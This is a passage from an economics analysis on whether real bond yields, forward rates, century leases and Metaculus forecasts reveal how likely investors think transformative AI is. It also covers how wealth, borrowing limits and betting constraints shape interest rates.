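Commentators mostly explain the recent rise without an AI boom. Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, blames fear of inflation and strong economic data, and National Mortgage News' *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026) adds geopolitical turmoil and supply shocks. Expected inflation can't be the only cause, because the ordinary thirty-year bond yielded 5.40% in November, only 2.16 points more than the inflation-linked one. But fear of inflation can still raise real yields if investors expect the central bank to respond with higher rates. A fund manager quoted in Metrobank's *Bond selloff is likely amplified by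 obscure economic rate* points to government debt and investment in AI, both of which increase the demand for capital. Halperin attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy. He also mentioned borrowing by AI companies, such as a Meta bond of about $27 billion. That borrowing shows that the companies expect good profits, which is a much weaker belief than expecting 30% growth.

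### What makes up a linked yield

A thirty-year yield is not simply the average short-term rate that investors expect over thirty years. Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, a note for the Federal Reserve, divide the yield on an American linked bond into three parts:

linked yield = expected average real short rate + real term premium + liquidity premium

The real term premium pays investors for the risk that real rates will change. Someone who buys a thirty-year bond and has to sell it after five years will lose money if yields have risen. The premium can be negative, however, if long bonds tend to gain value in bad times, because they then work like insurance.

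The term premium can also change for a purely arithmetic reason. Take the earlier example of a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% in twenty years, with η at 1. If the boom comes, the short-term real rate will be 31% instead of 3% for the last ten of the thirty years. The expected average short rate therefore rises by 0.1 × 28 × 10/30, or about 0.9 points. But the thirty-year yield rises by only 0.3 points, because the bond's price can't fall below zero even in a boom. By the definition above, the term premium has fallen by 0.6 points, although attitudes to risk haven't changed. The rise in the yield therefore understates the rise in the expected short rate.

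The liquidity premium pays investors for holding a bond that is harder to sell than an ordinary Treasury bond. In *Tips from TIPS*, D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2018) find that it raised yields on inflation-linked bonds above true real yields by as much as one percentage point when the United States first issued them, and by up to three points in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Anyone who read the crisis yields as growth forecasts would have wrongly concluded that investors were becoming more optimistic.

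D'Amico and colleagues find that two other features of linked bonds matter much less. The first is that payments follow the price index with a delay of a few months, so the holder gets no compensation for inflation just before the bond matures. The second is a deflation floor, which means that at maturity the Treasury repays the original or the inflation-adjusted principal, whichever is greater (St. Louis Fed, *30-Year 1.0% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Bond, Due 2/15/2049*). The floor makes the bond slightly more valuable and so lowers its yield. Grishchenko, Vanden and Zhang (2013), in *The Informational Content of the Embedded Deflation Option in TIPS*, find that the floor's value varies over time and is related to expectations of deflation. For a new thirty-year bond it should be worth very little, because it pays out only if prices are lower in thirty years than they are today.

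### How models separate the parts

Nobody can observe these parts separately, so economists estimate them with term-structure models. They assume that a few hidden factors drive all yields, and that bond prices are consistent with one another, so that nobody could make a riskless profit by trading between them. They first use past data to estimate how the factors move, which gives a forecast of future short rates. They then work out what short rates investors would have to expect to justify today's bond prices if they did not mind risk. The difference between the two forecasts is the term premium. To find the liquidity premium, D'Amico and colleagues add a factor that affects inflation-linked bonds but not ordinary ones.

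The estimate depends heavily on how long interest rates take to return to normal. Suppose the real short rate is 4%, its normal level is 1%, and the ten-year real yield is 3.5%. If half of the gap closes every two years, the short rate will average about 1.8% over the decade, leaving a term premium of 1.7 points. If half of the gap takes ten years to close, the average is about 3.2% and the term premium is only 0.3 points. A few decades of data contain too few long swings in interest rates to determine which speed is right, so D'Amico and colleagues also use surveys of forecasters' expectations for inflation and short-term rates.

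Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch (2010), in *Inflation Expectations and Risk Premiums in an Arbitrage-Free Model*, use a similar method but ignore the liquidity premium and leave out the early years of the inflation-linked bond market. They focus mainly on inflation, and find that investors' long-term inflation expectations were stable and that the extra yield for inflation risk was volatile but close to zero on average.

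Kim and colleagues compare several such models. The models give similar estimates of inflation five to ten years ahead, from 2.0% to 2.4%, but their estimates of the real short rate over the same period differ much more. The model by Christensen and colleagues gives 1.4%, and its estimates have been near the top of the range for most of their history. Estimates from another model, by Abrahams and co-authors, stayed near zero from the late 1990s and were negative almost half the time. Kim and colleagues put the range at 0.5% to 2% when they include models based on other economic data. This 1.5-point range is nearly as large as the rise in the American thirty-year real yield since 2022.

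The same problem affects any reading of today's yields. The New York Fed estimated that the natural rate of interest was 1.65% in the second quarter of 2026 (Kitco, 2026). If investors expect short-term real rates to stay there, about half of the 3.24% yield must be premiums. If the premiums are zero, investors expect short-term real rates to average almost twice the current natural rate for thirty years. *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest* (Hartley, Hoover Institution, April 2026) avoids the premiums by using central banks' surveys of market participants about long-run policy rates.

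Bond prices may not add much to the other evidence. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?* (2025), a post from the New York Fed, found that market-based measures of the natural rate did not help to predict real interest rates once economists already had estimates from macroeconomic models. This is a serious problem for inferring small changes in growth expectations from yields, but less of one for the argument about AI, because the historical data contain no period in which investors had reason to expect explosive growth.

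D'Amico and colleagues assume that the hidden factors in their model follow bell curves, which gives almost no probability to a jump in real rates from 3% to 31%. If investors began to take a small chance of such a jump seriously, a model like this would probably wrongly attribute much of the rise in yields to the term premium rather than to higher expected real rates.

Chow and colleagues use raw yields on inflation-linked bonds and don't try to remove the premiums. They acknowledge the problem in the forum post, but reply that their argument requires only that raw yields predict growth, even if those yields include premiums. That is reasonable as long as the premiums behave as they did in the past. It doesn't help much with a bond whose premium has changed by several percentage points, as seems to have happened in Britain.

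### The rate for years 20 to 30

A forward rate is the rate for lending between two future dates, and today's yields determine it. Suppose an investor borrows $100 for twenty years at 3.12% and lends it for thirty years at 3.24%. She pays nothing today. In twenty years she owes $184.90, and ten years later she receives $260.30, both in today's purchasing power. She has in effect arranged a loan that starts in 2046 and ends in 2056. Its yearly rate f satisfies

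(1 + f)¹⁰ = (1.0324)³⁰/(1.0312)²⁰ = 1.408

so f is about 3.5%. A quick approximation gives the same answer: 3 × 3.24 − 2 × 3.12 = 3.48%.

The true figure is slightly higher. The formula assumes a single payment at maturity, but the official yields are par yields (Alphacast, *Daily Treasury Par Real Yield Curve Rates*, 2026), which are for bonds that pay interest every six months and trade at face value. Correcting for this gives about 2.9% for the first ten years, 3.5% for the next ten and 3.7% for years 20 to 30.

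Forward rates are better than yields for working out when investors expect an event, because a yield averages over every year until the bond matures. For example, if investors were certain that 30% growth would start in year 20, the thirty-year yield would be 12.3%, the same as if they expected steady growth of 11.3% from tomorrow. But the forward rate for years 20 to 30 would be 31% in the first case and 12.3% in the second. A 10% chance of the year-20 boom would raise that forward rate by a full point, but the thirty-year yield by only 0.3 points.

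Current rates rise gently across the three decades, with no decade standing out, as they would if investors only wanted a little more compensation for lending for longer.

Forward rates have drawbacks too. They magnify errors, since a mistake of 0.1 percentage points in the thirty-year yield shifts the forward rate by 0.3 percentage points. They still include a term premium. And in an economy with capital, short-term rates start to rise before growth does, so a high forward rate for the 2040s could reflect a boom that investors expect in the 2050s.

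### Why a British bond yielded −2.4%

Chow and colleagues also cite a fifty-year British inflation-linked bond as evidence that markets did not expect transformative AI. The government sold it on 23 November 2021 at a real yield of −2.3883%, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Syndicated launch of £1.1 billion of 0⅛% Index-linked Treasury Gilt 2073* (2021). Investors paid about £356 for each £100 of face value, in return for 12.5 pence a year and £100 in 2073, all adjusted for inflation. They ordered sixteen times as many bonds as were on sale, even though those who held them until 2073 would lose about 70% of the purchasing power they had invested.

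This yield makes no sense if read literally as a growth forecast. With η at 1 and ρ at 1%, the Ramsey rule would imply that consumption would shrink by 3.4% a year, falling by more than 80% by 2073. (The bond is linked to the retail price index, which tends to rise faster than consumer prices, so its true real yield was slightly higher, but not by enough to matter here.) The American thirty-year real yield was about two percentage points higher that month. Transformative AI would affect both countries, so different beliefs about it are unlikely to explain much of that gap.

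Demand from pension funds is a better explanation. Suppose a fund has promised someone £100 of purchasing power in fifty years. At a real yield of 1%, it needs £61 today, but at −2.4% it needs about £337. Such a fall in yields could ruin a fund that holds shares. A fifty-year linked bond would gain as much value as the promise does, so the fund wants the bond for safety even at a very high price. Domestic investors bought about 94% of the issue, and the head of the debt office said it especially suited institutions with liabilities of fifty years or longer. Stapleton reported in *DMO sells 50-year linkers at record yield lows* that experts blamed "structural" imbalances in the market when an earlier linked bond sold at −1.32%.

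The price then collapsed. The debt office sold more of the 2073 bond at a yield of −0.4% in November 2022 (UK Debt Management Office, 2022) and at 1.2% in December 2024, when its price before inflation adjustment was £61 (UK Debt Management Office, 2024). The first buyers' investment had lost 83% of its purchasing power in three years. Hardly anyone's forecast of long-run growth can have changed enough to justify that. Neither the very low level of long British yields nor their rise since then is therefore good evidence of what investors expect from AI.

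Central banks can distort yields in a similar way. When the Bank of England buys long bonds, other investors bear less interest-rate risk and accept a lower term premium. The *Quarterly Review* shows that the Bank's holdings of British government bonds fell from £427 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to £366 billion, or 17% of the market, in the first quarter of 2026. Private investors have to absorb the difference, which tends to raise yields without any news about growth.

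Heavy government borrowing can also raise real yields without any change in expected growth, by reducing how much yield investors will give up for the safety and convenience of government debt. Fear of default raises real yields too. A government can't reduce the real value of inflation-linked debt through inflation, so in a fiscal crisis it might be more tempted to miss payments or change the index. AJ Bell's *UK pays record yield on 30-year gilt despite bumper demand* connects the 5.8% yield on an ordinary British bond, the highest in the debt office's history, with pressure on the public finances.

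### Bonds and leases that last a century

Bonds with even longer maturities might seem ideal for someone who thinks transformative AI is fifty years away. Chow and colleagues mention a 100-year Austrian bond that yielded less than 3% when they wrote. The bond is nominal, so expected inflation should have raised its yield above the real rate.

Very long bonds are worse than thirty-year bonds for detecting expectations of transformative AI. Most of their value comes from payments in the first few decades. If a 100-year bond pays 3% interest and yields 3%, the payments in the first thirty years make up 59% of its value, and those after year fifty only 23%. Its yield also responds little to unlikely but extreme outcomes. Suppose there is an even chance that the yearly interest rate will be 1% or 5% for the next century. A single payment at the end of it would then yield 1.7%, well below the average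 of 3%, because nearly all of its value comes from the case in which rates stay low. A 50% chance that AI will make the payment worthless before it is due adds at most 0.7 percentage points to its yield, compared with 2.3 points for a payment due in thirty years.

Property prices also show how people discount the distant future. In Britain and Singapore, people can buy a home outright or buy a lease of 99 to 999 years. The price difference between a 100-year lease and outright ownership is what buyers will pay today to have the home after the lease ends. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel (2015) found that 100-year leases sold for 10–15% less than similar homes sold outright. They concluded that buyers discount benefits a century away at less than 2.6% a year.

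If rents grow steadily, a lease of T years should sell for a fraction e^(−kT) less than outright ownership, where k is the discount rate minus the growth rate of rents. A difference of 10–15% at 100 years means k was about 2%.

The method measures only k, the gap between the discount rate and rent growth, so it can hardly detect an expected boom. If η is 1 and rents grow as fast as consumption, faster growth raises the discount rate and rent growth equally, and k stays the same. Extinction risk would increase k, because it raises the discount rate without raising rent growth. If an extinction hazard of 2% a year raised k from 2% to 4%, the price difference would shrink from 14% to 2%, since buyers would pay hardly anything for a home's use after the lease ends. The differences that Giglio and his co-authors found therefore suggest that home buyers weren't expecting such a risk. But their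 data end in 2013, when few home buyers had heard of extinction risk from AI. Many English leaseholders also have a legal right to extend their leases, which makes the price difference harder to interpret.

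## What interest rate would given AI timelines imply?

Anyone with a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can use it to predict bond yields and compare the prediction with actual yields. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues did this with the most influential forecast of the time, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how many computations a second a human brain performs and projected when computers would match it. According to the 2023 draft, her median date for transformative AI was 2050 when she published the forecast in 2020, and she revised it to 2040 in 2022.

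### The 2023 calibration

The post turns Cotra's 2022 forecast into a yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived already. The chance is 2% a year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. These imply about a 45% chance by 2043 and a 63% chance within thirty years. Chow and colleagues assume a 15% chance that everyone dies when AI arrives, a figure they take from the philanthropic FTX Future Fund. Otherwise, growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and stays there. They set η to 1 and ρ to 1%.

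Without AI, this model gives a real rate of 2.8% at every maturity. With Cotra's probabilities, the thirty-year rate rises to 5.9%. The rates for shorter bonds are lower, about 4.4% at ten years and 5.3% at twenty, because AI has less time to arrive before they mature. The actual thirty-year rate was 1.6%, so the model was more than a point too high even without AI. Chow and colleagues give more weight to the three-point increase from AI than to the level of the rate.

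In this model, the thirty-year rate depends little on whether AI brings a boom or extinction. Raising the chance of extinction on arrival from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After ten years of 30% growth, people are almost fourteen times as rich and value an extra dollar about a fourteenth as much, so a bond that pays out then is worth little more than one that pays out after extinction. For the same reason, AI would still raise the rate by about 2.4 points if the EIS were 2 instead of 1.

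The date of arrival matters much more. The last column of the table gives the post's results, and the middle column gives the thirty-year probability that each forecast implies.

| Forecast of transformative AI | Implied chance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 16% | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 31% | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 63% | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.5 |
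| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 |

Chow and colleagues concluded from these results that markets did not expect Cotra's timeline or anything shorter, and were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

The last two rows assume that the yearly chance of AI arriving stays the same after the first deadline passes, so a 50% chance by 2032 becomes an 88% chance by 2052. But some people who expect AI soon also think progress will stall for decades if current methods fail. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 and otherwise does not arrive within thirty years, the thirty-year rate rises by only about 2.3 points. The 6.5-point figure therefore depends as much on the chance of AI arriving after 2032 as on the chance of it arriving before then.

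The outline of the November 2023 draft no longer includes this exercise.

### Why a bond's price understates a possible boom

A 63% chance of either extinction or 30% growth adds only three points to the interest rate, while certain growth of 30% adds 28. The first increase is so much smaller because a bond's price is an average of discount factors (the value today of a dollar paid in each possible future), not of interest rates.

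Suppose investors think the real rate over the next thirty years is equally likely to be 3% or 31%. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years is worth $41.20 today at 3% and 3 cents at 31%. An investor who doesn't know which rate will apply pays the average of these two values, $20.61, so the bond yields 5.4%, compared with the 17% average of the two rates.

All but 3 cents of the $20.61 comes from the future without a boom, so a bigger boom would lower the price by less than 3 cents. Although the price has halved, a yearly return only 2.4 points higher is enough to make up for the loss over thirty years.

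### The largest rise that a given probability allows

The same reasoning gives a limit on how far any chance of transformative AI can raise a yield. Let P be the probability that it arrives before the bond pays, in T years. Let D₀ be the average discount factor in the futures without it, and D₁ the average in the futures with it. The bond's price is then

price = (1 − P) × D₀ + P × D₁

Finance theory usually assumes that discount factors are above zero, because otherwise an investor could get a payment that is sometimes valuable for nothing. Andrews and Farboodi relax this assumption and allow a discount factor of exactly zero after extinction or in a post-scarcity economy. It still can't be negative, so the price can't fall below (1 − P) × D₀. If AI leaves D₀ unchanged, the yield therefore rises by at most

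−ln(1 − P)/T

This is the formula for a pure extinction risk, and here it is a ceiling for every kind of transformative AI. The table gives the ceiling in percentage points, calculated from the formula rather than taken from published estimates. The figures use continuous compounding, and yearly compounding would make them slightly higher.

| Probability before the bond pays | 10-year yield | 20-year yield | 30-year yield |
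|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 13.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 |

For the five forecasts in the post, the ceilings are 0.6, 1.2, 3.4, 6.9 and 13.9 points, slightly above what the full model predicts. So the simple formula is a good substitute for the full model when the bond has a long maturity and growth after arrival is very fast.

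If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, yields at every maturity rise by at most 69 percentage points divided by the number of years until the median arrival date. For example, the 2023 draft reports that the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a median of about 2059 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. That was 37 years away, so even if such AI were transformative from its first day, expecting it should have added at most 1.9 percentage points to yields.

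Yields can exceed the ceiling if the prospect of AI also changes the futures without transformative AI. For example, if AI raises growth from 2% to 3% in all of those futures, yields rise by another percentage point when η is 1. Competition to build up wealth before AI arrives could also push yields above the ceiling.

Adding bad outcomes to those futures would lower yields. When Chow and colleagues included a 20% chance that the economy stops growing for good by 2053, AI under Cotra's timeline raised the thirty-year rate by 2.1 percentage points instead of 3.1. They considered 20% unrealistically high, but zero growth is a mild bad outcome. A 6.5% chance of a collapse that leaves people with a tenth of the consumption they would otherwise have had would cancel the whole effect of Cotra's timeline, if bonds still pay in full and η is 1, because an extra dollar is worth ten times as much after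 the collapse. If η is 2, a 0.6% chance is enough.

If AI alone has raised yields by a given amount, P must therefore be at least a certain size. But low yields alone don't set a maximum for P, because investors could believe that AI is very likely to arrive and still want bonds as protection against a disaster. Chow and colleagues' conclusion from low rates also requires the assumption that investors see little chance of becoming much poorer.

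### Working backwards from today's yield

Turned around, the formula gives the smallest probability that could explain a given rise:

P ≥ 1 − e^(−T × rise)

The thirty-year American real yield was about 3.25% in November 2026. Suppose it would have been 2% if nobody expected anything from AI. Expectations about AI would then have raised it by 1.25 points, so P is at least 1 − e^(−0.375), or 31%. If booms and extinction both make the bond nearly worthless and nothing else changes, 31% is a reasonable estimate as well as a minimum. This is the probability held by the investors who set the price, and the average investor's may be different.

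The 2% is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| 30-year real yield without AI | Points left for AI to explain | Smallest probability within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25% | 0 | 0% |
| 3% | 0.25 | 7% |
| 2.5% | 0.75 | 20% |
| 2% | 1.25 | 31% |
| 1.6% (the yield at the end of 2022) | 1.65 | 39% |
| 1% | 2.25 | 49% |

Economists do not know to within a percentage point what real interest rates would be without AI. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, attributes a fall of about 5 percentage points in the natural rate of advanced economies to changes in how much capital people supply and how much firms demand. If a quarter of that fall has since reversed for reasons unrelated to AI, the reversal accounts for all of the 1.25 points.

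The consumption model cannot settle the question either. Using the forum post's no-AI rate of 2.8%, the minimum probability would be 13%. With η at 2, the model predicts a no-AI rate that is already above actual yields.

Forward rates also give a rough timeline. If the no-AI rate is 2% in every decade, the current forward rates of 2.9%, 3.5% and 3.7% for the next three decades imply a probability of arrival of at least 9% within ten years, 21% within twenty and 34% within thirty. The last figure is slightly higher than 31% because these forward rates account for the bonds' interest payments. But a term premium that rises with maturity would produce the same pattern without any expectation of AI.

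### Ten years or thirty, and 5%, 10% or 30% growth

The ceiling is much less accurate for short bonds or a modest boom. If AI arrives in year eight and growth jumps to 30%, a ten-year bond pays out after only two years of faster growth, when people still value the payment. If growth rises only to 5%, the payment keeps most of its value even after decades.

The next table allows for this. It assumes that growth is 2% until AI arrives, that the yearly chance of arrival is constant until the bond pays, and that η is 1. The first two columns of figures show how many percentage points yields rise if AI has a 50% chance of arriving before the bond pays. The last two show the probability of arrival by then that would raise yields by one percentage point.

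| After arrival | 50% chance, 10-year yield | 50% chance, 30-year yield | One-point rise, 10-year yield | One-point rise, 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% growth | 0.8 | 0.7 | 61% | 66% |
| 10% growth | 1.9 | 1.4 | 29% | 40% |
| 30% growth | 4.4 | 2.0 | 14% | 29% |
| Extinction | 6.9 | 2.3 | 10% | 26% |

One percentage point is a sensible threshold, because real yields often move that far for ordinary reasons. By this standard, ten-year yields are strong evidence against a 50% chance of 30% growth within ten years. The ten-year yield is about 2.9%, so for that chance to be consistent with it, the yield without AI would have to be −1.5%. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is even harder to reconcile with today's yield, since the yield without AI would have to be −4%.

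A 14% chance of 30% growth within ten years would raise the yield by only one percentage point, and a 10% chance would raise it by 0.7 points. Chow and colleagues write that markets put "very low probability" on arrival within ten years. Their evidence supports a probability well below one half, but it can't distinguish 10% from zero.

Thirty-year yields are weaker evidence against AI timelines. A 50% chance of 30% annual growth within thirty years would add only two percentage points to them, about as much as real yields rose during 2022. Any conflict between bond yields and a 25% chance of transformative AI by the 2050s would therefore be too small to detect.

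Halperin told the Mercatus Center that growth above 10% would "certainly" raise interest rates a lot. That is right if investors are sure such growth is coming, because yields would then rise by 8 percentage points with η at 1. If they see a 50% chance of it within thirty years, yields rise by 1.4 points. The direction of the effect is also disputed for growth of this size. In the model posted on Marginal Revolution, where growth reaches 11%, yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. The extra return on stocks rises from 6% to more than 20%.

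Growth of 5% can't raise yields by more than three percentage points even if it is certain to start tomorrow, which fits Halperin's view that such growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. The 2023 draft cites a survey of European economists in which 64% thought AI would raise world growth to 4–6% over the following decade, although many commented that they expected a smaller increase. Bond investors could share that view without a noticeable effect on yields.

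### Forecasts from 2026

The shortest timeline in the post gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027, a deadline that has almost passed. American growth was still 2% or 3% when Halperin spoke to the Mercatus Center in March 2026. Investors who ignored that forecast have lost nothing so far, but a single outcome is weak evidence against a 50% probability.

Yields have become easier to reconcile with Cotra's timeline. At the end of 2022, the thirty-year yield was 1.6% and her probabilities should have added 3.1 points, so the yield without AI would have been −1.5%. If her yearly chances start in 2027 instead of 2023, they add about 3.3 points. The yield is now 3.24%, so without AI it would be about zero. That is low, but the actual yield was below zero in November 2021. However, this explanation would require AI to account for almost the whole rise since then, and most commentators give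 other reasons.

Newer forecasts are much more confident than Cotra's, at least about when the technology will arrive. Andrews and Farboodi report that forecasters on the website Metaculus have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95% since late 2023. If human-level AI meant either 30% growth or extinction soon afterwards, a 95% chance would raise the thirty-year yield by about 10 percentage points, from an assumed 2% without AI to 12%, almost four times its actual level.

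However, human-level AI might not have such effects within thirty years. The table shows how the predicted rise depends on the chance that it does, assuming human-level AI itself is 95% likely.

| Chance that human-level AI proves transformative before the bond pays | Overall probability | Largest rise in the 30-year yield, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.3 |
| 25% | 24% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 48% | 2.1 |
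| 75% | 71% | 4.2 |
| 100% | 95% | 10.0 |

Metaculus has a directly relevant question about when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a single year. Andrews and Farboodi note that it had only 144 participants in June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 for the main question about general AI. The crowd's confidence about human-level AI is therefore little guide to the probability of transformative growth, which is what bond prices depend on. An investor who agrees with Metaculus about the technology, but gives human-level AI only a one-in-three chance of proving transformative within thirty years, would expect AI to add about 1.25 percentage points to the thirty-year yield. If she also thinks the yield would be 2% without AI, she will find today's price about right.

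## Who sets the interest rate when investors disagree and cannot borrow freely?

Investors disagree about how likely transformative AI is, and each can trade on her own view. How far her view moves the interest rate depends on her wealth and how much she can borrow.

### Averaging beliefs by wealth

Economists usually start with a complete market, in which people can trade payments that arrive only in one particular future, such as a dollar in 2056 if an AI boom has begun by then. An investor who thinks a boom is likely buys payments that arrive if it happens and sells payments that arrive if it doesn't.

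If utility is logarithmic, she divides the money she sets aside for 2056 among the possible futures in proportion to the probabilities she gives them. Someone who puts the chance of a boom at 80% spends 80% of that money on the boom. If investors are also equally patient, prices come out the same as if everyone held a single probability P, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

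Here w₁ is the first group's share of all wealth and P₁ is the probability it gives to a boom. Suppose people who own 10% of the world's wealth put the chance of a boom within thirty years at 80%, and everyone else puts it at 2%. The market's probability is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 2% = 9.8%. By the bound on yields, this adds at most 0.34 percentage points to the thirty-year yield. If everyone put the chance at 80%, the yield could rise by up to 5.4 points.

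In his interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet reflected in interest rates. One reason may be that the people with these expectations own too little wealth to move the wealth-weighted average much. If those who give a boom an 80% chance own 1% of the world's wealth, the market's probability is only 2.8%, and they raise the thirty-year yield by less than 0.03 percentage points, however much they know about AI.

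Bets in a complete market would be so large that, in the earlier example, the convinced tenth would own 82% of all wealth if the boom came and 2% if it did not. Nobody trades on close to this scale, partly because most of the necessary contracts do not exist. A contract that pays out after human extinction could not exist, since nobody would be left to collect. People who expect extinction can act on that belief only by spending more of their wealth now, so each group's view of that risk affects the interest rate in proportion to the group's share of today's consumption.

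The plain average also assumes logarithmic utility. If η is 2 and the two groups account for 10% and 90% of today's consumption, the same beliefs can raise the thirty-year yield by 0.44 percentage points instead of 0.34. The yield rises more because both groups expect to profit from their bets with each other, so both feel richer and want to spend more today.

### When people cannot spend their future income

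In practice, lenders rarely accept expected future wealth as security. An AI researcher who expects to be a millionaire in ten years can't borrow against that expectation at a bank.

A simple example shows how much borrowing limits affect the interest rate. Suppose half of all households are sure that their income will rise from 100 this year to 130 next year, while the other half expect a rise from 100 to 102. Nobody can store output, utility is logarithmic, and households discount future utility at 1% a year. If people can borrow freely, each optimistic household borrows about 6 from the others, and the interest rate is 17%. If each can borrow at most 2, the rate is 7%. If they can't borrow at all, it is 3%, the same as if nobody expected a boom.

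With a borrowing limit, the Euler equation becomes an inequality:

u′(C₁) ≥ β(1 + r)E[u′(C₂)]

For someone at her borrowing limit, the left side is larger. She would gain by consuming more today, but nobody will lend her the money. If she becomes more optimistic, she still consumes the same amount, so her opinion no longer affects the interest rate. The rate depends on marginal savers, the people who can still save a little more or less and for whom the two sides are equal. They tend to be the people who value future money most, which here means those who don't expect a boom.

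People who are convinced that transformative AI is coming can push interest rates up for a while if they have savings. Someone with $500,000 in government bonds can sell them and spend the proceeds, which raises yields. Once she has sold them all, she can't push yields up any further unless she can borrow.

Borrowing limits have this effect only because people differ. If every household in the example expected an income of 130, nobody would want to lend, and the rate would be 31% whether or not borrowing was possible. Missing insurance markets do not by themselves overturn the argument either. Andrews and Farboodi note that Chow and colleagues reach similar conclusions in some models with incomplete markets in the 2026 version of their paper. Werning's result on uninsured income risk is of this kind.

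So it matters a lot who the marginal savers in government bonds are. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Vissing-Jørgensen and by Fatih Guvenen suggesting that different people may set the prices of safe and risky assets. Some large buyers have no view about growth. For example, a British pension fund that needs an inflation-linked bond to match the pensions it has promised will buy one whatever its managers think of AI.

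### Can anyone profit by correcting the rate?

In their forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish advise anyone who thinks markets underestimate AI to borrow cheaply now or bet on rising rates. These trades should also help correct the rate. They estimate that about $1 trillion is at stake in American government bonds, which is reasonable as an order of magnitude. About $24 trillion of tradeable federal debt was outstanding at the end of 2022. If its average duration was six years, a rise of 0.7 percentage points in all yields would have cost its owners about $1 trillion. But no trader could have collected that much, because heavy selling would have lowered prices before the trader finished selling.

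Borrowing at a low interest rate is very useful to someone who expects transformative AI, because she can spend the money before it arrives. Suppose she takes out a thirty-year mortgage and spends the money on travel. If AI makes everyone rich, she can repay the loan easily, and if it kills everyone, she never has to. She benefits even if other investors never come to agree with her.

But her borrowing barely changes the interest rate. The world saves roughly $30 trillion a year. A billionaire who spent an extra $1 billion would reduce that by 0.003%, and would get little enjoyment from the extra spending. About 30 million people would each have to spend an extra $10,000 to reduce world saving by 1%.

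A bet on rising rates can be much bigger than anyone's spending, but critics of the argument doubt that a well-informed investor would want to make it. A trader who bets this way profits when yields rise, but she needs time to spend the profit before AI makes money useless. The day before AI arrives, a contract that pays out the following week is worth nothing to anyone who knows AI is coming. An informed buyer would not pay for it a day earlier either, unless she expected to sell it to someone less informed. By this reasoning, a bet on rising rates is a bet that many other people will change their minds early enough for the trader to use her profit, and the best-informed traders might do better to spend their money on enjoying themselves instead.

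This objection is right that the profit depends on other people's opinions, but the bet can still be attractive. Suppose an investor borrows a thirty-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of $100. She sells it for $38.42, at a yield of 3.24%, and earns a real return of 1.5% a year on the cash. If bond yields rise to 6% within five years, she can buy the bond back for $23.30 and make about $18. If yields haven't moved after five years, she loses a little under $4. If AI arrives before yields move, her loss hardly counts against the bet, because the money would have been useless to her anyway. So the bet is worth making if she thinks a rise to 6% is at least a fifth as likely as five more years of unchanged yields. Many people who expect AI soon would accept that, since they also expect the evidence to become more obvious before it arrives.

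Investors have already profited from this kind of repricing. People who bought Nvidia shares in early 2023 because they expected rapid AI progress made large gains while economic growth was still far below 30%. They also had reason to hope that owning assets would still matter after transformative AI, since it might arrive gradually or governments might protect property during the transition.

The Nvidia example also suggests why interest rates might stay low. An investor with limited capital will put it where she expects the highest return, which for someone who foresaw the AI boom was in chipmakers' shares. If she sold government bonds to buy the shares, she pushed yields up slightly, but the effect was limited by how many bonds she owned.

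Betting against bonds is also hard to sustain. An investor who bet against a fifty-year British inflation-linked bond at a yield of −1.32% would have seen its price rise by about 72% by the time such yields reached −2.39%. She would have had to find that much extra money or give up the bet. Yields later rose, but too late for anyone who had run out of cash. A professional who makes this bet with other people's money also risks her job, and if she is betting on extinction, her employer will not survive to reward her for being right.

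Once a sizeable minority of investors starts to worry, bets of this kind can therefore bring forward a rise in rates that was coming anyway, but they can't make the rate reflect what only a few well-informed people know. If traders pushed the thirty-year yield to 6% while most savers still expected ordinary growth, those savers would see the bonds as a bargain and buy them, which would push the yield back down.

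### A race to own capital

AI could make people much richer on average but leave many of them poorer if machines take over their work. In two papers, the economist Caleb Maresca modelled how people might prepare for that and reached opposite conclusions about interest rates.

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI does two things on the day it arrives. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI replaces all human labour. The total amount of labour stays the same, so wages keep flowing, but they go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of that labour, relative to the average, depends on how much capital k it owns at that moment compared with the average household's K:

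share = (k/K)^θ

Maresca writes λ for θ, and the formula includes a scaling factor that makes the shares add up to 100%. If θ is 0, everyone gets an equal share. If θ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. At higher values, richer households get a still larger share. Maresca does not specify how richer households win the larger share; it could be through markets or politics.

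In Maresca's model, households save more because they want to be wealthier than their neighbours when AI arrives. They all start with the same wealth and beliefs, and they all increase their saving by the same amount, so nobody gets ahead. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they could agree to save less.

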